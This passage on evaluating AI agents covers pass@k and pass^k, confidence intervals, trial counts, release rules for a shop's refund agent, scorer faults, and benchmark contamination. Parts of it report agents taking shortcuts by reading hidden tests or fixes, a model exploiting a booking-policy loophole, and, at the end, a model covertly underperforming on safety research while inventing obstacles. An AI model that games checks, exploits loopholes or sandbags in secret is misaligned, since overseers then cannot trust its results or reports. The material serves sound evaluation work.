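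Whether this changes a ranking depends on how far apart the agents' scores are. In *Accelerate Bench*, the same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only close neighbours swapped places. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found less stable rankings when they tested three agents on two models. They ran each of the six agent-model pairings 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical variation between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

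### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent is reliable on any particular task. Two other measures that help are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used pass@k for programming problems, where a model can write many solutions and a test can pick out one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to behave consistently. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

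pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose the shop runs the kettle refund 10 times and the agent succeeds 6 times. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of those trials. Only C(4, 3) = 4 of them contain nothing but failures, and C(6, 3) = 20 contain nothing but successes. So

pass@3 = 1 − 4/120 ≈ 96.7%

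pass^3 = 20/120 ≈ 16.7%

The formula with combinations gives the right pass^3 on average. Cubing the observed success rate is simpler (0.6³ = 21.6%), but it overestimates pass^3 on average because the observed rate is itself uncertain. For example, if the agent's true success rate is 60%, its true pass^3 is 21.6%, but cubing the rate from ten trials gives an average of about 25.9%.

For a set of tasks, the shop calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. The average can distinguish two agents that both have a 75% pass rate. One has a 75% chance of succeeding on each task, so its pass^3 is 0.75³ ≈ 42%. The other always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^3 is 75%. The second agent is easier to deploy because the shop can send the tasks that agent always fails to a person.

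Real agents fall between these two. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was roughly 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸).

The shop should use pass^k for refunds, since a customer gains nothing if the agent would have paid the right amount on a second attempt. pass@k could suit the kettle report, because an employee can ask for three drafts and use the best one, provided they can recognise it. Attempts that break the rules also need to be rejected first, because they can score highest. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Once Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had rejected such runs, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

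### A confidence interval for the pass rate

If the agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, attempting each one once, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 180 passes in 200 tasks, p is 90% and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 86% to 94%. For the 36 passes in 40 tasks at the beginning of this section, the interval runs from about 81% to 99%, which includes the old version's 85%.

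The formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If the agent passes all 200 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the agent could never fail. When there are no failures, a better upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. With no failures in 200 trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/200 = 1.5%.

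It's tempting to reach 200 trials by running 20 tasks ten times each. But ten more refunds of order 4417 say nothing about an order with a voucher, or a customer who has lost the receipt. Miller separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If V is the variance in pass rates between tasks, W is the average variance between trials of the same task, and the agent tries each of n tasks K times, then

standard error = √((V + W/K) / n)

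More trials per task shrink only W/K. The table uses Miller's example in which the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 6.5 points |

Treating the 200 trials in the second row as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points, half the true one. Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

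Repeated trials still work well for a narrower question. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent still handles these 20 tasks, the variance between tasks doesn't matter, and ten trials of each are much better than one. Similarly, the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues show how precisely a developer can measure an agent on those 500 bugs, but not how it would do on others.

### How many trials a comparison needs

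Suppose the old version really succeeds 85% of the time and the new one 90%. How many trials would the shop need to notice? It first has to choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting a real one. For independent trials, the number needed for each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

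The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The shop's 40 tasks were nowhere near enough.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take far more trials to detect than large ones. Telling 90% from 89% takes almost 15,000 trials per version, while telling 90% from 70% takes about 60. Anthropic can recommend starting with only 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent often have large effects.

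The shop can save trials by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task. If a task is hard, both versions will tend to fail it, and such failures reveal nothing about which version is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Suppose the new version alone succeeds on 8% of tasks and the old version alone on 3%. The difference is still 5 points, but the variance in the formula falls from 0.2175 to

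0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075

and the number needed falls from about 680 to about 340. The saving depends on how strongly the versions agree about which tasks are hard, and it would disappear if their results were unrelated.

Repeating each task also helps if individual results are noisy. In one of Miller's examples with 198 tasks, running each task ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gains can be larger on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that running each agent through their 500 bugs about 9 times would detect a 2-point improvement on those bugs, and about 36 times would detect a 1-point improvement.

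The shop also has to decide in advance which comparison counts. If it compares two equally good versions on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### A release rule for the kettle agent

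Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test suite. A *regression suite* contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has broken. A *capability suite* contains tasks the agent still often fails, so its pass rate has room to rise. Averaging the two together would hide a refund task that has started failing if the agent improved on harder tasks at the same time.

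The shop could combine the two suites with separate rules for dangerous actions and for writing:

| Part | What the shop runs | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Checks on every trial in every suite | None occurs |
| Regression suite | 40 familiar tasks, 10 trials each | At most 8 failures in 400, and fewer than 3 on any one task |
| Capability suite | 100 harder tasks, 10 trials each, on both versions | The confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 5 points |
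| Judged quality | A model judge on new reports, corrected for its errors | The whole interval for the share of good reports lies above 60% |

These numbers are examples, but the shop can calculate how often an agent would pass under them. An agent that succeeds in 99% of regression trials will fail more than 8 of them only about 2% of the time. If its success rate has dropped to 95%, it will almost never pass. At 97%, it would still pass about 15% of the time, so a shop that wants to detect such a small decline needs more trials. The limit for single tasks catches a fault that the total could hide, because a task that now fails half the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least three trials out of ten.

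Forbidden actions include refunding more than the customer paid, paying twice, and paying before verifying who is asking. They need an absolute limit for the same reason a wrong refund needs a gate.

Even so, a clean result doesn't prove that the agent is safe. If no forbidden action occurs in 400 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 75 in 10,000 conversations. The refund service should therefore block forbidden payments itself. The shop also mustn't rerun a failed suite until it passes. An agent that takes a forbidden action in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of getting through a 100-trial suite without one, and a 75% chance of passing at least one of three runs. Google's rule of reporting a flaky test only after three failures in a row would be dangerous here, because the variation comes from the agent and will affect customers too.

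The capability suite has to show that the new version isn't much worse. Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show this, because a very small test would hardly ever find a significant difference. Suppose the new version scores 1 point lower, with an interval from 6 points lower to 4 points higher. The difference isn't significant, but the new version could still be 6 points worse, so it doesn't meet the condition. If the two versions are equally good, the shop needs roughly 1,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point fall on these tasks. With a 10-point margin, it would need about 260 of each.

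Judged quality gets its own threshold because its errors are different in kind. In the previous section, the corrected share of good reports was 62%, with an interval of 53% to 70%. The shop can't conclude from this that the share is above 60%, so it would have to label more reports, improve the agent or openly accept a lower threshold. It shouldn't lower the threshold just because the new version missed it.

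The shop should also add new, recent cases to each round, as *RADE* recommends. Otherwise the developers may gradually fit the agent to the 140 tasks they keep seeing. After release, the shop can run the regression suite every week, even if it has changed nothing, so that it has some chance of noticing an unannounced update before its customers do.

### The cost of trials and suites that become too easy

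If a trial costs 20 cents, the 400 regression trials cost 80 euros, and 1,000 capability trials of each of the two versions cost another 400 euros. That is affordable before a release but wasteful after every small edit, so the shop might run ten tasks once each during the day and the full suites only for versions it plans to release.

Longer tasks cost much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the cost of running agents once through 300 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 with one kind of agent software cost $171 and succeeded on 42.3% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,610 and succeeded on 39.3%. Nine runs at the higher price would cost about $14,500. Agent software can affect cost as much as the model does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate from list prices that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the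 server could reuse more of the first agent's input from a cache.

Test suites also become less useful for measuring progress as agents improve. Anthropic gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose from 30% to more than 80% within a year. When most of the tasks an agent still fails are very hard or faulty, even a large improvement barely raises its score. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer work.

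Improvements are also hard to detect when the score is nearly perfect. Telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 independent trials per version. Once the agent passes a capability task almost every time, the shop can move it to the regression suite, where tasks should have a high pass rate, and replace it with a harder one. The agent will then score lower on the new capability suite even if it hasn't changed, so the shop has to run the old version of the agent on that suite too before comparing versions.

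## Finding faults in the tests themselves

A test can catch a support agent that refunds the wrong amount, but if the grader accepts wrong refunds, the tests pass and nobody has a reason to investigate. The grader's faults can therefore stay hidden for a long time. Chen points out that no test checks the oracle (here, the grader), even though every test run uses it. A false fail is a little easier to notice because low scores annoy the developers, though they will usually blame the agent first.

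### A scorer that left the right answer behind

To find the correct final state, τ-bench's scorer resets the database and applies the reference tool calls. It never puts the agent's data back. If the agent forgot to refund the kettle, the sequence would be:

| Event | Refund on order 4417 in the database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says goodbye without paying | None | |
| The scorer takes a fingerprint of the agent's database | None | |
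| The scorer resets the database and applies the reference refund | 48.00 euros | |
| The scorer compares the two fingerprints | 48.00 euros | Fail (correct) |
| A second scorer reads the database later | 48.00 euros | Pass (wrong) |

τ-bench's own software uses only the first verdict, which is correct, so this fault doesn't affect the scores it reports. The wrong verdicts came from Chen's evaluation harness, which scored each trial separately after the conversation ended.

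Other users had already reported that the scorer leaves data behind. Chen measured the effect on 4,320 trials of four agents. The model provider offered no way to reproduce the original runs, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on clean copies of the database. All 33,402 tool replies matched the originals character for character. The number of trials that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The success rate, which also depends on whether the agent's replies contain certain text, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 trials changed from success to failure, and none changed the other way.

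| Agent | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

With the fault in place, nearly every completed conversation passed the database check, so the first column mostly shows how often an agent ended the conversation properly and mentioned the required text.

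DeepSeek's lead in that column was too small to be meaningful. After the correction, it was 8.8 percentage points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 15.6 points. The top two Qwen models are too close to rank. These results come from 30 retail tasks and one provider, so they are better evidence about the scorer than about which model to buy.

The scorer also adds the reference calls to the record of the agent's actions. Chen cites a user's audit that found such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 public records of airline trials. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had called no tools. A check that reads these records would credit the agent with steps it never took.

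### Testing a scorer with known answers and planted faults

A known-answer control gives the scorer a case whose correct verdict the tester already knows. In Chen's controls, the scorer must pass the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required output. It must fail an agent that does nothing and an agent that says the required words without making the required changes.

Five further checks concern the state of the database and the record of actions:

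- Scoring a trial must leave both unchanged.
- Scoring it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The verdict must not depend on the order in which the harness scores the trials.
- If the scorer crashes, it must restore the data and report the error.
- After the conversation ends, the database must still contain what the agent left there.

Chen tested these eight checks with fault injection, which means deliberately planting faults in the scorer. The seven kinds of fault had 21 variants, including a scorer that always passes and one that ignores the database. Chen planted each variant in the retail scorer, the airline scorer and a small artificial one, making 63 combinations. Separate tests confirmed that the fault changed the scorer's behaviour in 57 of these, and the checks caught 54 of the 57. They raised no alarm on the repaired scorer. On a copy of the original τ-bench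 scorer, the last check in the list raised an alarm for every task that Chen sampled.

All three misses involved the same fault, with one miss in each scorer. The scorer crashed but suppressed its error message, so the check for crashes found no error and recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Anyone who runs such checks should investigate an unexpected "not applicable" as carefully as a failure.

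The checks also missed a fault that Chen hadn't planted. The τ-bench scorer looks for a required number anywhere in the agent's reply, so if the right answer is 48, it also accepts 148 and 480. None of the known-answer controls used a wrong answer that contained the right one.

The checks found 54 of the 57 planted faults, but Chen wrote all of those faults, so the result doesn't show how many unknown faults the checks would find. The method also failed to transfer to a second benchmark, AppWorld, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from AppWorld's records.

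### Good work that fails

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults in the test. For example, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%.

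Most of that gain came from changing the agent software, not from the grading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the team that built the benchmark, the software change raised the score from 42% to 78%, and corrections to nine tasks then raised it to 95%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that agent software can differ even within one benchmark: τ-bench comes with four versions. One version ends the trial after a single badly formed tool call, while another lets the trial continue after the same error.

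The rounding fault in CORE-Bench came from an attempt to be lenient. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three results with standard deviation s, the usual formula is

mean ± 4.3 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ mean ± 5s

When the code gave exactly the same result three times, s was zero and the interval shrank to a single value, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to fail a correct answer.

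Nobody noticed the rounding problem while agents were weak. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%, and an agent that can't get the code to run never gets far enough for rounding to matter. Graders may therefore need to be rechecked whenever agents improve, even if the graders themselves haven't changed.

An agent can also fail a test because it followed the instructions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions gave a target score lower than the one required to pass. Models that stopped at the stated target failed, and so did worse than models that ignored it.

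Whether Opus 4.5 or the grader was right about the loophole the model found in τ²-bench is less clear. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader expected the agent to refuse them. Anthropic's system card for the model describes two ways around the rule. The agent could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin, change the flight, and downgrade again. The policy allowed each step, but the airline had presumably written the rule to prevent such changes.

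Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed this and other faults:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good on the original tasks, but their scores differed by ten points on the corrected ones. A company has an interest in the outcome when it corrects a test its own model is failing, so it helps that Anthropic submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors.

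Anthropic also found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. The shop could have a similar problem if it refuses refunds after 30 days but allows exchanges at any time. An agent could exchange the old kettle for a new one and then refund the new one. The shop has to decide whether to allow this and write its decision into the policy before grading the agent on it.

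Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often a recorded failure is not the agent's fault. They examined 150 failed trials from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two models judged every trial, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the trials, the agent had done the task and the grader was wrong. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from 0 out of 24 on one benchmark to 5 out of 23 on two others, but samples this small give only a rough idea of the differences. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong.

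The same test suite can contain both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject working programs because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete programs because they barely check the requested feature. The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks. Since they fail fewer than 20%, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

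Careful screening in advance doesn't remove all such faults. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that faults remained.

### Passing without doing the work

In the simplest kind of false pass, a test passes an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In many of these tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. An agent that printed all the data it could find scored slightly higher, 40% and 9.6%, because its replies happened to contain the required text.

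The same scorer does well on harder questions. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, researchers replayed a successful τ-bench trial, and it passed again. When they corrupted one database entry or a required answer, the trial failed, as it should. But an empty trial passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* now warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults and recommends a version without them.

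An agent can also pass because of what an earlier trial left behind. Suppose the shop's harness doesn't reset the database between trials, and the agent refunds order 4417 correctly in the first trial. If the agent does nothing in the second, the check still finds exactly one refund of 48.00 euros and passes the agent. Leftovers can cause failures too. If old files fill the disk, several trials may fail for the same reason.

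Other agents find the answer instead of working it out. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from real software projects, and some of the practice copies included the project's later history, so an agent could look up the bug fix and copy it. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for such shortcuts in 3,810 passing trials from five benchmarks. Code flagged suspicious commands, a model judge read every transcript, and a second judge challenged the first one's verdict. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade.

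Violation rates varied widely by model and benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 had violations on 73% of the tasks compared and GPT-5.6 Sol on 68%. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had violations on 11% and 0%. On Terminal-Bench, no model had a rate above 13%. These rates may be higher than per-trial rates because a task counted if any of the model's passing trials on it contained a violation.

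The drop may not mean that the newer models are more honest. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to project histories and the internet, so the newer ones may have had fewer chances to cheat. The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts by hand and agreed on 31. The judges gave the same labels as the researchers on all 31, but those were probably the easier cases.

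A shortcut affects the score in the same way whether or not the agent meant to cheat. The US standards agency NIST argues that once a shortcut works, the evaluation no longer measures what its designers intended. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that takes the shortcut.

Closing one shortcut may leave another open. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the project history that contained the fix, and repeating the recorded cheat no longer worked. They had to run agents again to discover that a copy of the hidden test was still readable elsewhere on the machine, and one of the seven new attempts read it. In another task, three models had downloaded a finished description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one of the three models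 succeeded, in one attempt out of three.

### A checklist for the kettle tests

The shop can do the first three steps without running the agent at all, so they are quick and should come first.

1. Run the reference answer. A script refunds 48.00 euros on order 4417 and submits the expert's report, and both must pass every grader. A harmless variation, such as "48 euros" in the message to the customer, must pass too.

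2. Run an empty answer and several deliberately wrong ones. The wrong answers should be close to the right one: a refund of 480.00 euros, a refund on order 4471, two refunds of 48.00 euros, and the expert's report with the 5 leaking lids changed to 7. Each must fail, and the check meant to catch it should be the one that fails.

3. Score the same trial twice and compare the database before and after. The shop should use a failed trial, because a scorer like τ-bench's gives a correct trial the same verdict both times. Comparing the verdicts isn't enough. When Chen tried that alone, it caught none of the 57 planted faults.

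4. Isolate the trials. Each one needs a fresh copy of the database and files, and the agent must not be able to read the reference answers or the graders. To test the reset, the shop can run a successful refund and then an agent that does nothing. The second trial must fail.

5. Suspect any task that nobody passes. A person should try to complete it with exactly the tools and information the agent has. CORE-Bench's team found that one of its tasks depended on a dataset whose web link no longer worked, so no agent could have passed it.

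6. Read transcripts of passes as well as failures. Rereading only the failures can only raise the score. If 5% of the passes are false, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. When there are too many to read, a model can search them first. NIST gives its model reviewers a rubric of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and a category for anything else. People should still read some of the transcripts in which the model found nothing wrong.

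## How far a passing score predicts usable work

Even if a kettle report passes every check in a sound test suite, the manager may have to rewrite it before using it. To find out how often this happens, evaluators have to ask the people who would use the work whether they accept outputs that passed. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for computer code, because a program can test code and an experienced programmer can also judge it.

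### Passing the tests and passing review

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent's patch (its change to the code) only has to pass the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer would then decide whether to merge the patch into the shared code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would at work, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

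The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about code as they do about reports, and many of these rejections were probably over small points, since on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accept an agent's patches for 34% of the bugs, its adjusted rate is

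0.34 / 0.68 = 50%

After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human work, their acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR got much the same result with an easier standard, which counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

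Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Those are false passes, since the tests missed wrong behaviour. But many of the rejected patches worked and were just badly written. Some were verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions. The tests didn't check code quality, so an agent can improve a lot without getting more patches accepted. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality.

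METR qualifies this result in several ways. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run, and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap seemed to grow over time, but the evidence for this was weak and lost statistical significance when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

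METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had similar results. On 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its patches and found that none could be merged without changes. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on an average task. An estimate from four patches is very rough, but it suggests that most of the work can still be done in a patch that isn't ready to merge.

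### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, a month before METR's larger study. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem is that the tests reject good work. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark before counting any faults in the unaudited tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails.

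The other reason is contamination, meaning models have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. This is hard to prevent because the bugs come from public projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

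Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so it's hard to tell whether any particular score was too high or too low. OpenAI's audit also raises doubts about METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR had checked 27 bugs and found only one exception, but those bugs weren't a random sample, and the audit suggests that exceptions are more common among the hard tasks. Some of the agents' acceptance rates may be too low as a result. The finding about patches that passed doesn't depend on this assumption.

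Epoch AI's page tracking scores on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later found many broken tasks there too.

### Newer models on checkable tasks and on judgement

The best-known measure of current models is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is often several times shorter than a person's. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can differ widely from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results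 on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

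The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

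Most of the tasks behind these measurements are also tidier than ordinary work, since they are self-contained, have clear criteria, and can be scored by a program. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so an employee who knew the project would probably be faster. When METR applied the same method to its maintainers' verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. METR is much more confident in the direction of that change than in its exact size, because the benchmark has few long tasks.

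The November update added work that a program can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff rated them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) also reports that none was good enough to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both accounts could be accurate if the bar was a minimum standard and METR wanted something better before adopting a design. Models have improved at this kind of work, but with so few judgement tasks, it is hard to estimate how fast they will improve.

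In a different test, models have to recognise good work instead of producing it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were fairly clear. Another researcher would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score measures agreement with experts, so a model would lose a point for rejecting a proposal the experts preferred, even if it correctly saw that the proposal would not have produced useful research.

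### Following a choice to its result

One way around that difficulty is to carry out the choice and measure the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for decisions about which experiment to run next. Each of its eight tasks is a machine learning research problem, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor. Its final score comes from test data it never sees.

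Nobody has to judge whether an experiment was a clever idea, because a poor choice uses up processor time without improving the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed to reach the same score

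If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

How fast models appear to improve depends on what the tester chooses to measure. Leading models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025, as measured by the compute multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the quality of the final result, ignoring how quickly the model reached it, the doubling time was 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

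The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a weakness that the multiplier alone would not show. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

These tasks were designed to be easy to score, with fast and reliable feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of them without telling the models how their results would be scored or showing them any scores as they worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions. Still, losing about half of the multiplier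 is consistent with a good part of the models' skill being the ability to improve a score they can see.

The shop could test the kettle report in a similar way with old data. It could give the agent the tickets from March, ask which problem most needs attention, and check the answer against the complaints, returns and injuries recorded from April to June. A report that dismissed the lid as a minor annoyance would do badly if returns for leaking kettles then tripled, even if it had read well in March. This test takes longer to set up than a rubric. Luck also affects the result, since few complaints may follow a sensible warning, so the shop would need many cases from different products. Old records also wouldn't show what would have happened if the manager had followed different advice.

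### Giving the agent the same work under two descriptions

A poor output doesn't show whether the agent could have done better. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it for help with some safety research. Any one of those sessions could have been an ordinary failure, so OpenAI built matched coding tasks that described the work as safety research in one version and as research to make models more capable in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it didn't say that it was holding back.

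The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the same comparison, so the safety versions probably weren't just harder. The later model's drop was associated with ethical doubts. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

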